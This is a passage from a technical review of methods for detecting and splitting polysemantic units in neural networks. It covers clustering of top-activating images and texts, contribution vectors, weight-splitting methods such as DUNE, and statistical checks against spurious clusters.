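For two groups of 50 images this is 25D², but for groups of 5 and 95 it is 4.75D². The small group would have to be 2.3 times as far away to be equally hard to merge. The method is therefore likely to miss a concept that appears in only a few of the top images, and the five-image rule can remove it even if it forms its own group.

Unit 35 is the main example of an entangled unit. Its top images showed apples and sports scenes, along with three images dominated by a net-like pattern. The threshold of 15 gave three groups, and the net-like one was too small to keep. Removing it and the outliers left 52 of the 100 images, so "apples and sports" describes little more than half of the unit's top images. Unit 16, by contrast, had a single group of elliptical shapes. Other units combined peacocks with vans, or toilet rolls with the faces of one breed of dog. O'Mahony and colleagues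 found some entanglement in most of the units they analysed in this layer, though they give no count.

Unit 1 responds to underwater images, much like the unit that puzzled Nguyen and colleagues seven years earlier. At thresholds between about 14 and 17, its images form two groups, one of general underwater scenes such as coral and one of scuba divers. Above 17, they form one group. The two main groups of unit 35 stay separate up to about 28. So at a threshold of 15 both units count as entangled, and at 20 only unit 35 does. Reporting the range of thresholds that keep the groups separate would be more informative than reporting the number of groups at one threshold, although Ward distances also depend on group size.

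To check the concept vectors, O'Mahony and colleagues looked for the images that lie furthest along each one. For unit 35, these were apples for one vector and sports scenes for the other, with no mixing. They also found that the images in a group project much more strongly onto their concept vector than onto the unit's axis. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average projection of any set of points is always highest along the direction of their mean.

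They then tested the concepts from the first eight units on eight people, three of them experts. In four questions, the participants had to find the one image that belonged to a different concept from the rest, and they found it every time. In another four, they judged whether a given label suited a set of images. They accepted the label in 31 of 32 judgments (97%), and the one objection came from an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy".

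The test shows that the images along a concept vector look alike to people. It does not show that a unit's groups represent different concepts, since a diver would stand out among pictures of coral even if the unit represented only "underwater". It also does not show that the groups are complete. O'Mahony and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the images used to form the groups, and images of a concept that is rare in the sample may never reach the top 100.

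More recent methods for image models choose the number of groups automatically. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes one that clusters the image patches that excite a unit most, picks the number of groups with the best silhouette score, and matches each group to terms from a fixed vocabulary. The clustering always finds at least two groups, so it cannot identify a disentangled unit by itself. The number of patches also has a large effect on the results. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) ranks units by how clearly their top patches separate into groups, and also tests whether a split could arise by chance. The ranking based on 50 patches per unit correlated at only 0.42 with the ranking based on 40, and at 0.21 with the ranking based on 10.

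### Groups of texts in language models

For a language model, the top-activating inputs are passages of text. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 passages for each unit, spread across the top 1% of its activations. A separate language model converted each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The researchers then used k-means to sort the passages into five groups and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro describe what the passages in each group had in common.

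They fixed the number of groups at five for every unit, so this number can't distinguish one unit from another. Instead, they measured how similar the descriptions of the five groups are. If a unit responds only to units of time, all five descriptions will mention time, and their high similarity marks the unit as disentangled.

To test the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues compared a unit's activations on new texts written to fit a description with its activations on ordinary texts. A score of 1 means that the fitting texts always excite the unit more, and 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the best of a unit's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, against 0.64 for an earlier method that writes one description per unit. However, taking the best of five raises the score by itself, and the best of five still scored 0.65 when the descriptions were shuffled among units.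 The average over all five of a unit's own descriptions was also 0.65, about the same as for the earlier method. The clusters thus tend to produce at least one good description per unit, but this doesn't show that a unit responds to several concepts. The comparison with human judgement involved six units and one annotator, who was a co-author.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used language models for most of the sorting. They studied the 200 most frequently active units in each of four layers per model, using Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. From chat logs and web pages, they extracted the passages that excited each unit most. GPT-4o wrote broad descriptions of these passages, then split them into single conditions, each a sentence about when the unit activates. An embedding model turned the sentences into lists of numbers, HDBSCAN grouped them, and the sentence nearest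 the centre of each group became its description. GPT-4o then rewrote each description over up to five rounds, producing eight candidates per round and keeping the best.

Another model read each candidate and predicted the unit's activations on texts not used to write it. The candidate's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Compared with the same method without the rewriting step, rewriting raised the average score in every layer by about 0.05 to 0.10. In the fifth layer, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.51 for Llama and from 0.49 to 0.59 for Qwen. Both versions used identical groups, so the gain shows that the wording improved but doesn't show whether the groups are right.

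Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per unit in the Llama layers, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in the Gemma and Qwen layers. These numbers are hard to interpret because the method clusters sentences about the passages, not the passages. The minimum group size is two, so two similar sentences are enough to make a group, and a wordier description of the same passages can produce more groups.

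Two units from Llama's fifth layer illustrate the difficulty. Unit 2941 has three well-separated groups: familiar words with altered spelling, such as added accents or odd capital letters; irregular strings with no recognisable word behind them; and unusual runs of vowels or consonants. Liu and colleagues present these as distinct patterns, but "strange spelling" could describe all three. For unit 8893, the first round of descriptions mentioned calculation, the start of lines of code, and faulty or incomplete code. The final list has six descriptions, all concerning programming. Two are nearly the same, one about the "#" that starts a Python comment and one about the beginning of a comment line. Calculation, the condition least like the others and so the most promising candidate for a second theme, is missing from the final list, possibly because HDBSCAN left those sentences unassigned.

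### Facets and unrelated concepts

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls a unit faceted if its groups share a meaning, as when a cutlery unit responds to knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if they do not, as when a unit responds to dice and poetry. A cutlery unit can represent a single feature, so finding three groups is not evidence that three features share the unit. Unrelated groups such as dice and poetry are much stronger evidence that features share a unit. A count of groups, such as the averages for Llama and Gemma, does not distinguish faceted units from polysemantic ones.

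Gurnee and colleagues call their own definition subjective, because nobody has specified when two groups share a meaning. Almost any two things belong together under a broad enough heading. Knives, forks and spoons are all cutlery, knives and plates are both tableware, and even dice and poetry are both pastimes.

In practice, researchers set the boundary between concepts by convention. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) describes a method that can give a unit several labels but keeps only the top one if the labels' similarity, measured by the CLIP model, exceeds 0.81. O'Mahony and colleagues use their distance threshold, but suggest that it may be better to think of concepts as varying continuously, with divers and coral as two nearby regions. Kopf and colleagues set no boundary and report a graded score, which avoids an arbitrary cutoff but still depends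 on which model measures the similarity.

Barez and colleagues define polysemanticity by concepts that appear unrelated to a human, but their definition of a concept also includes ones that only the network uses. Two groups of inputs that look unrelated to a person could therefore share a property that nobody has named. A person can support the claim that two groups are facets of one concept by identifying that concept, but it is harder to establish by human judgement that no such concept exists.

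### Looking below the highest activations

A unit may also respond to a concept so weakly that the concept does not appear among the unit's top inputs. The first unit in the earlier three-feature example carried all three features, but its top inputs would show only one. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, therefore examined a unit's whole range of activations, whereas earlier methods of the same family used only the highest 0.5%.

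They worked mainly with the last layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, they collected all non-zero activations on a set of photographs with labelled regions, then used k-means to divide them by size into five clusters. Each cluster is an interval because the activations are single numbers. For each interval, they ran a search for the combination of up to three labels, joined by "and", "or" and "and not", that best matched the parts of the photographs where the unit's activation fell in that interval. They scored each match as the area covered by both the labels and the activations, divided by the area covered by either.

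In some units, the labels became more specific as the activation rose. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings. In other units, the labels changed altogether. Unit 368 was labeled with windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand and counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels from all its ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic by this standard. Mu and Andreas, who had developed the method for the highest activations, had found 31%.

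The comparison overstates how much the lower ranges reveal, because five ranges give five chances of finding unrelated labels. If each range independently had a 31% chance of containing them, 84% of units would have at least one such range. Ranges of the same unit are not independent, and La Rosa and colleagues also compared labels between ranges. Still, a figure near 85% could arise even if the lower ranges were no more mixed than the top one. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that the judgements were subjective and that the numbers are only an indication.

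Many of the labels for low activations have little meaning. The lowest range often received labels such as "black or blue or grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of labels in every range when they applied the method to untrained networks, and concluded that the method produces them by default when activations are random. These default labels accounted for 93% of the lowest ranges and 37% of the second-lowest, but almost none of the upper three. Even in the highest range, the labels matched only loosely, with an average overlap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

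The middle ranges do affect the network's predictions. Removing the activations in any of the upper four ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8% of the classifier's predictions. But removing those in the lowest range changed 9.7%, even though its labels were mostly the default ones, so a range can affect the output without representing a concept that is identifiable from the labels.

### Whether concepts have ranges of their own

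If each concept had its own range of activation, one could separate the concepts in an entangled unit by looking at how active it is. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that this is often possible in language models. They started from texts with known labels, such as news articles sorted by topic, and recorded each unit's activations separately for each label. These activations roughly followed a bell curve. They assigned each label the range

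mean ± 2.5 standard deviations

which contains almost 99% of the values under a bell curve. No clustering is necessary, because the labels already define the groups.

Such wide ranges overlap easily. If two labels have the same standard deviation, their ranges are separate only when the means are more than five standard deviations apart. When the means are two standard deviations apart, about 69% of the second label's activations fall within the first label's range.

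Haider and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of labels by how well a unit's activation distinguishes them. The table gives the share of pairs with little overlap (below 25%), followed by the share with heavy overlap (above 75%).

| Texts | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles by type | 86%, 4% | 67%, 9% | 27%, 24% |
| News by topic | 52%, 13% | 23%, 24% | 18%, 28% |
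| Messages by emotion | 56%, 12% | 22%, 26% | 4%, 42% |

The labels are mostly well separated in BERT, but in Llama, heavy overlap is more common than little overlap for news and emotions. BERT and GPT-2 had received extra training, while Llama had no training specific to these tasks. The measurements come from the second-to-last layer, where training for classification would tend to pull the labels apart, so the difference in training may explain part of the gap, though the models also differ in size and design. In GPT-2, the labels overlapped substantially in the early layers and began to separate only around the fifth or sixth of its twelve layers.

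To test whether the models use the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one label at a time. They set selected units to zero either always or only when the activation fell within the label's range. In GPT-2, on the encyclopedia articles, both methods reduced accuracy on the target label by about 80 percentage points. Accuracy on the other labels fell by 15 points when they zeroed whole units, but by only 1.5 points when they zeroed the range. In Llama, both methods eliminated almost all accuracy on the target label, but accuracy on the other labels also fell, by 91 points with whole units and 66 with the range. Zeroing only the range thus did less damage to other labels in both models, but in Llama it was far from isolating one label, as the overlap in the table would suggest.

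Their count of polysemantic units should also be interpreted with caution. They ranked units by average absolute activation for each label, and called a unit polysemantic if it ranked among the top 30% for more than one label. A unit with large activations on every text would rank highly for every label, even if it did not distinguish between the labels.

Other evidence suggests that a unit's concepts do not always occupy separate ranges of activation. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes units whose groups of related tokens overlap in activation level. O'Mahony and colleagues cite a unit in an image classifier that responded equally strongly to parts of cars and to cats' paws. Apples and sports scenes both appear among the 100 highest activations of their own unit 35, so dividing its activations into a few broad ranges would leave the two concepts in the same range.

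## Grouping inputs by the connections that drive the unit

Clustering inputs by the activations of a whole layer can separate them by features that don't affect the chosen unit. Suppose a unit responds to the sea, and one of its top images shows open water while another shows water with a large boat. The boat can make the two images far apart in activation space, even though it has no effect on the unit. Clustering might then produce a "sea" group and a "boat" group, making a disentangled unit look entangled. Several newer methods avoid this by comparing only the signals that drive the chosen unit.

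### Contribution vectors

Before the non-linear function, a unit's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations q, plus the bias b:

w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + … + b

Each product is the amount that one unit of the previous layer adds. Listing the products instead of adding them up gives the contribution vector for that input:

c = (w₁q₁, w₂q₂, w₃q₃, …)

A previous-layer unit with a weight of zero always contributes zero, so whatever it responds to drops out of the comparison.

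For example, a unit might have a weight of 1 on each of four previous-layer units, which respond to ears, fur, water and the horizon, and a weight of 0 on a fifth, which responds to boats. Its bias is 0.

| Input | Previous layer's activations | Contribution vector | Unit's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Open sea | (0, 0, 2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 2, 0) | 4 |
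| Sea with a boat | (0, 0, 2, 2, 6) | (0, 0, 2, 2, 0) | 4 |

The open sea's activation vector is 6 away from that of the sea with a boat but only 4 away from the dog's, so a clustering method would merge the open sea with the dog first. The two seas have identical contribution vectors, and the dog's is still 4 away. The dog's contribution vector is also at right angles to the sea's, because no previous-layer unit contributes for both the dog and the sea.

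If we leave out the boat, we can use the two groups to split the unit's weights (1, 1, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The first part gives 4 for the dog and 0 for the sea, and the second gives 0 for the dog and 4 for the sea. For any activations (p, r, s, t), the parts give p + r and s + t, which add up to the original value. We have to add the parts before applying the non-linear function. If the parts are 3 and −2, their sum is 1, which a ReLU leaves unchanged, but applying the ReLU to each part and then adding would give 3.

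An exact sum is not evidence that a split is meaningful. The sum would be just as exact if we had paired ears with water and fur with the horizon, but each part would then give 2 for the dog and 2 for the sea, so the split would not separate the dog from the sea.

### Contributions compared with activations

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) clustered the contributions to units in the layer before the output of three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101). They calculated each contribution by multiplying a previous-layer unit's activation by a gradient, which measures how fast the chosen unit's activation changes with that of the previous-layer unit. When the chosen unit only adds up weighted inputs, the gradient is the weight, and the products form the contribution vector described above.

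For each unit, the method takes the 100 images that activate it most and uses k-means to divide their contribution vectors into a fixed number of groups, usually two. The centre of each group defines a "virtual" unit, and a new image belongs to the virtual unit with the nearest centre. In ResNet-50, one unit split into virtual units for printed letters and for orcas, and another split into virtual units for badgers and for hot dogs with ketchup and mustard.

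They compared this with the activation clustering of O'Mahony and colleagues. To judge the groups, they cropped each image to the region that mattered for the unit and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Contributions gave better-separated groups than activations in all three networks, for every number of groups from two to five. Unit 1028, which responds to vegetation on the horizon, shows why. Some of its images also contain airplanes or boats, which increase the distances between activations even though they are irrelevant to the unit.

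The comparison somewhat favours contributions, because the crops remove the background that affects the activations. Dreyer and colleagues also chose the crops by tracing the unit's activation back to the pixels, using a technique closely related to the one that produced the contributions. But the crops show the part of the image that matters for the unit, and the groups should reflect that part.

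Grouping by contributions can also keep together images that look different. Unit 271 in ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, so a method based on appearance would classify the unit as entangled, although it may represent a single shape. Grouping by contributions can fail when some images have very similar contribution vectors. Many of the top images for unit 614 show lacewings, a kind of insect, and the vectors for these images are so close together that they distort the grouping.

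For most units in ResNet-50, sorting the images into two groups made those within each group look more alike, but the improvement was large for only a few hundred of the 2,048 units. Dreyer and colleagues inferred that most units in the layer are fairly monosemantic. O'Mahony and colleagues had found entanglement more common, but they studied a different network and used different criteria.

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, used contribution vectors to study GPT2-small, the smallest version of GPT-2. Foote ran 10,000 web texts through the model and, for each unit, kept the first texts, up to 100, that reached at least 75% of the unit's highest known activation. Taking the first 100 rather than the strongest 100 makes less common behaviours more likely to appear. Foote then computed one contribution vector per text, at the token where the unit was most active.

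The distance between two vectors was 1 minus their cosine similarity, so the distance was 0 when they pointed the same way and 1 when they were at right angles. Hierarchical clustering merged the vectors up to a distance of 0.5, so the number of groups could differ between units. Foote then repeated the clustering without multiplying by the unit's weights. Including the weights reduced the median distance within groups from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between groups from 0.63 to 0.73.

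This result supports using contributions, but the weights also change the distances between vectors. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, the entries they scale dominate every vector, and this alone can make groups tighter and further apart. Repeating the test with another unit's weights would show how much of the improvement is specific to the unit under study.

One unit in the seventh layer had six groups, two of which concerned numbers of events. Foote found such related groups, or facets, to be quite common in GPT2-small. In another unit, the main behaviour outnumbered a second one by almost 50 to 1. With at most 100 texts per unit, the second behaviour appeared in only about two texts, so the five-image minimum of O'Mahony and colleagues would have discarded it. More texts would be needed to distinguish a rare concept from a pair of odd examples.

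### Dividing the unit's weights

Virtual units can sort inputs, but they are not part of the network, so researchers cannot switch one off to see what changes. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues therefore divided the network's weights in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025). They used class labels instead of clustering. For each channel in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer that mattered for two ImageNet classes, they averaged the contribution vectors for each class. They counted the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the two averages was below 0.5.

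Channel 1660, for example, matters for digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two averages have a similarity of 0.47. Hesse and colleagues replaced each such channel with one new channel per class and a third that corrects for the weights both new channels share. On images of the first class, the first new channel averaged 114% of the original activation and the second averaged −9%. On images of the second class, they averaged −21% and 125%. The separation was therefore good but incomplete, and an image generated to activate the clock channel still contained traces of cauliflower.

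*DUNE* describes a method that needs neither class labels nor a correcting channel. The name stands for "disentangling units with no error". The method treats each unit separately:

1. Collect the parts of images on which the unit's activation is highest. The main experiment used 400,000 parts per unit out of about 2.6 million.
2. Compute a contribution vector for each part and scale it to length 1, so that the grouping depends on which previous-layer units contribute and not on how strongly they do.
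3. Group the vectors with HDBSCAN. Average the vectors in each group, giving more influence to those that clearly belong to it.
4. Replace the unit with one subunit per group and divide every incoming weight among the subunits.

The division of the weights depends on the group averages. For each previous-layer unit, the method compares the sizes of its entries in these averages, ignoring their signs. It looks for the smallest set of groups that satisfies

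ρ × (smallest entry in the set) > (largest entry outside the set)

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The subunits for these groups share the weight equally. If no set satisfies the condition, all the subunits share it. The following examples have three groups, A, B and C, and ρ = 0.5:

| Entries for A, B and C | Comparison | Who receives the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | A alone: 0.30 > 0.20 | A receives all of it |
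| 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | A alone fails; A and B: 0.25 > 0.10 | A and B receive half each |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 | A alone fails; A and B fail | A, B and C receive a third each |

A lower ρ requires a clearer lead before a weight goes to only some of the subunits. The method tries 20 values of ρ for each unit and keeps the one that makes each subunit respond most to its own group and least to the others. It also divides the bias among the subunits. The shares of each weight and of the bias add up to the original values, so the subunits sum to the unit's value before the non-linear function on any input, and the network's output changes only by rounding errors.

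### The results for DINOv2

The main test of *DUNE* used the last layer of a version of DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels. The method split the layer's 768 units into about eight times as many subunits. *DUNE* compared these with sparse autoencoders of the same size. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate a layer's activations using a few active features from a large set. Replacing the original activations with these approximations can reduce the model's accuracy.

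In the comparison, the coherence score measures how similar a unit's 100 top images are in DINOv2's representation. SIM@1 is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between a unit's activations on new images and those predicted from a single concept. It therefore covers weak activations as well as strong ones. The last column shows how much of the variation in the original activations each method preserves.

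| Method | Coherence | SIM@1 | Classification accuracy | Variation preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| *DUNE* | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

A random division of the weights into the same number of subunits gave a coherence of only 35.7 and a SIM@1 of 13.4. The improvement therefore comes from the contribution vectors and not merely from having more units. The exact sum cannot show this, because a random division can preserve it equally well.

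Three other models also judged the subunits by comparing grids of top images. The subunits won 67% of their comparisons, against 43% for the original units. A form of matrix factorisation won 78%, but it preserved only 57% of the variation.

Clustering activations with HDBSCAN and using the cluster centres as new features gave a higher coherence score (80.1) but a lower SIM@1 (25.7) than clustering contributions. The coherence score favours clustering activations because it measures similarity in the same activation space that produced the clusters. The two methods also build their features differently, so the difference in SIM@1 doesn't isolate the effect of clustering contributions instead of activations.

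The clustering method also matters. Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means, while keeping the same contribution vectors and weight rule, lowered coherence to 52.7 but raised SIM@1 slightly to 35.6. Which grouping is better can therefore depend on the score used.

Repeated runs of *DUNE* gave subunits with an average similarity of 92%, compared with 87% for the most stable sparse autoencoder. The comparison is uneven because the autoencoders started from different random values each time, while *DUNE* has no random starting values and used the same data in each run. Its runs differed because of small numerical variations in the clustering software, so the 92% does not measure whether new images would produce the same groups.

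The results varied in other models. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional classifier, splitting the units raised coherence from 9.9 to 32.7 but SIM@1 only from 18.2 to 18.5. The best sparse autoencoder reached 33.0 on SIM@1.

In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model, generated descriptions predicted the activity of the subunits better than that of the original units (75.9 against 62.1), although the best alternatives scored 80.7. A language model was also given four passages that activated a subunit and one that did not belong, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 20.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and 38.3% of the time when only strong activations counted. The subunits seem to have clearer meanings at high activations than at low ones.

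### Removing one concept from a description

Because the subunits are part of the network, the researchers could also test whether intervening on them is more precise. They used LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images and describes them. For an image with a cake, they asked the model whether the image contained a cake and measured how much each subunit pushed the answer towards "yes". They then suppressed the subunits with the largest effects and had the model describe the image again. A successful intervention removes the cake from the description but keeps the other objects.

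The experiment covered 2,955 pairs of an image and a concept. In each of the following settings, the intervention removed the target concept in slightly more than half of the descriptions:

| Units suppressed | Target concepts removed | Other concepts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 55% | 41% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 53% | 60% |
| *DUNE* subunits | 54% | 67% |

The subunits therefore separate the effects of different concepts better than the original units. But the experiment did not compare them with randomly divided units, and smaller parts could allow finer adjustments even if the divisions were arbitrary. The subunits were also selected by their effect on the answer about the target, so the experiment did not test whether each subunit stands for one concept.

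### Do different concepts take different routes?

All these methods assume that different concepts activate a unit through different paths in the network. Dreyer and colleagues assumed that each pure feature has its own unique subgraph, and *DUNE* calls a similar premise "a simple assumption".

As a partial check, Hesse and colleagues took pairs of ImageNet classes that depend on the same channel and compared the similarity of their average contribution vectors with the similarity of their names in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Nearly all the pairs whose contribution vectors had a similarity below 0.5 had very different meanings, so different routes usually went with different classes in this layer. But averaging over a class merges any separate routes within it, so the check could not detect a single concept that reaches the channel by several routes.

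*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one such concept, a dog's head in any pose, which a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to. According to the paper, networks of this kind tend to detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two. If a unit has weights (1, 1) on a left-facing and a right-facing detector, the two kinds of image might have contribution vectors of (4, 0) and (0, 4). These are at right angles, like those of the dog and the sea, so the method would split a unit for one concept into two. The contribution vectors alone don't show whether the two routes carry one concept or two.

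Research on larger circuits also casts doubt on the idea of a single route. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can each reproduce the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that parallel circuits in the language model Llama-2 7B write the same answer at once. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), what researchers describe as a single Texas feature in a language model can be several features acting together.

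This redundancy would mislead clustering when different inputs use different routes, as with the left-facing and right-facing dogs. If several routes are instead active together on every relevant input, they contribute to the same entries each time, and the inputs form one group.

The opposite error occurs when different concepts drive the unit through the same connections, which is likely if units in the previous layer also respond to several concepts each. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single connection stands for 25 possible ones that cannot be considered separately.

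Suppose a unit has weights (1, 1), concept A activates the two previous-layer units at (3, 1), and concept B activates them at (1, 3). The unit's value is 4 for both concepts. Their contribution vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the unit would not be marked as polysemantic under the threshold Hesse and colleagues chose. Dividing the weights into (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives one part with values of 3 for A and 1 for B, and another with values of 1 for A and 3 for B, so each part still responds to both concepts. A combination of the two previous-layer units could separate A from B exactly, but a rule that divides one weight at a time cannot use such combinations.

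Inputs can also take different paths through earlier layers and still have the same contribution vector, because the vector records only the overall activation of each unit in the previous layer. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) shows how an overall value can hide different paths. In a small network for handwritten digits, a strongly active unit had little overall effect on the score for "3" because its large positive and negative effects travelled along different paths and cancelled out. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering whole circuits in future work, which might reveal such differences.

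### Splitting a unit and superposition

Even when the premise holds, a clean split doesn't show that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose the unit with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) is the only one in its layer. The dog and the sea both give 4, so later layers cannot distinguish them. The unit still splits perfectly into a dog part and a sea part, because the contribution vectors contain information from the previous layer that the unit's output does not.

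If the layer also has a second unit with weights (1, 1, 0, 0), the layer's activations are (4, 4) for the dog and (4, 0) for the sea. The second unit gives the strength of the dog, and the first minus the second gives the strength of the sea. The layer represents two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition, but the first unit is still entangled and splits as before. Its contribution vectors depend only on its own weights and the previous layer, so adding more units and features to the layer would not change them.

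The number of subunits is not a count of features either. In DINOv2, about 6,000 subunits replaced 768 units, but the researchers had adjusted the settings to match the size of the sparse autoencoders, and they note that subunits of different units may encode the same concept. The subunits can also reflect distinctions that the layer's 768 activations do not preserve, because they receive 3,072 activations from the previous layer. The modified network adds each unit's subunits back together, so the later layers receive the same 768 numbers as before. Evidence of superposition would have to come from recovering more than 768 features from those numbers.

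## Whether the clusters are real or made by noise

Chance can also produce a mixed label profile or a distinct cluster. Measurement error can make a unit that carries one concept appear to carry several, and clustering can divide a continuous spread of units or inputs into groups that look distinct. Neuroscientists have encountered both problems in recordings of brain cells, and some of their tests would also work on artificial network units.

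### Noise in a label profile

In the earlier example of label sparsity, a unit that mainly changes one label scored 0.63, the same as a unit that changes three labels equally, because it also changed eight other labels by 0.1 each. If those small changes are measurement errors, the first unit's true score is 1, the highest possible, so errors on the other labels can only lower it. The formula uses absolute values and squares, so an error of −0.1 lowers the score as much as one of +0.1, and the two do not cancel.

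The effect depends on how large the errors are compared with the real change. For one real change of 1 and eight errors of size e, the score is

s = (3 − (1 + 8e) / √(1 + 8e²)) / 2

| Size of each error | Label sparsity | Number of equal changes that would give the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 8.3 |

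Units with weak effects therefore tend to look more mixed than units with strong ones, even if both are disentangled. A unit that affects none of the labels also gets a score, which averages 0.27 if its nine entries are independent errors from the same normal distribution.

Measuring the profile twice, on separate halves of the data, can expose such errors. Suppose the real change of 1 appears in both halves, but the eight errors have random signs and four of them reverse sign between the halves. Averaging the halves cancels those four and leaves the other four at 0.1, which raises the score from 0.63 to 0.81. The score of a unit that really changes three labels would stay at 0.63.

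The small entries need to be compared separately. In this example, if positive and negative errors are equally common in each half, the two whole profiles have a correlation of 0.92 because the one real change dominates both, but the correlation among the eight small entries is zero.

Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, checked whether each neuron's whole response profile was consistent across trials. They recorded 20,046 neurons in mice that felt the position of an object with their whiskers and reported it by licking left or right. They split the trials into two halves, computed each neuron's average response at each time point in each half, and excluded the 3,970 neurons whose two profiles had a correlation below 0.5. This removes neurons without a consistent response, but a neuron with one large,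 reliable peak can pass even if the rest of its profile is noise.

For label profiles made with an image generator, as in *Linking in Style*, each half also needs its own regression. An error in a unit's regression coefficients changes every generated image in the same way, so splitting only the example images would leave the same error in both halves. No split can reveal a consistent bias, such as a segmentation program that always counts the base of the ear as part of the head.

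### Groups in data that have none

Clustering can produce false groups even when the measurements are accurate. Methods with a fixed number of groups, such as PURE, return that number whatever the data look like. Even HDBSCAN can label regions that are dense only by chance as clusters if the minimum cluster size is small.

A good silhouette score does not rule this out. Take points spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with no gap anywhere. With k = 2, k-means cuts the line in the middle. For a point at position x in the lower half, the average distances to its own group and to the other group are

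a = x² + (1/2 − x)², b = 3/4 − x

The silhouette is 2/3 for the point at 0, 3/4 for a point at 1/4, and 0 for a point at the cut. The average over the whole line is 0.63, which counts as a reasonable clustering by the usual rule of thumb.

The silhouette score is lower when the points spread out in many directions, but it can still be positive for every point. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, scattered 400 artificial neurons evenly over the surface of a sphere in nine dimensions and divided them into between two and eight groups with a version of k-means. No neuron had a negative silhouette. Most values were small, while artificial neurons with four built-in groups had mostly large values. The silhouette to expect without groups therefore depends on the shape of the data, so no single threshold works for all datasets.

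Maps made with t-SNE, or the similar method UMAP, can also show separate clusters in random data. A few points can lie close together by chance, and the map can exaggerate their separation from the rest, especially when the method is set to preserve only a few neighbours per point. Yang and colleagues found that only this setting, called perplexity, affected their map among those they varied, although the results were similar for values from 30 to 100.

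A significant difference between two groups also doesn't show that the groups are real. If we place 100 points along the line above and split them into two groups with k-means, the group means are 0.25 and 0.75. An ordinary t-test gives a t-value of about 17, and anything above 2 usually counts as significant. The test assumes that the groups were chosen without looking at the values, but k-means uses the values to form groups that differ. Selective inference methods correct for this by comparing the observed difference with the differences expected among datasets that would have led to the same groups.

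Holding back some of the points when we find the groups does not help, because assigning them to the nearest group afterwards again sorts them by the values we want to test. Testing the groups on new measurements of the same points removes the effect of measurement error, but the two halves of the line would still differ, because points near 0 really are different from points near 1. A difference in the groups' averages therefore does not show whether there is a gap between them, which is what we need to know.

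Clusters can be reproducible even when no gap separates them. If points lie along a continuous line, for example, k-means with two clusters will split every new sample near the middle. Yang and colleagues divided their neurons into 94 clusters on a t-SNE map. A second clustering method recovered 59 of them, which contained 74% of the neurons, and 48 of the 86 clusters in an independent dataset were easy to match to one of the original clusters. These matches show that the same types of response recur across mice, but a continuous distribution with the same shape in every mouse could also produce them.

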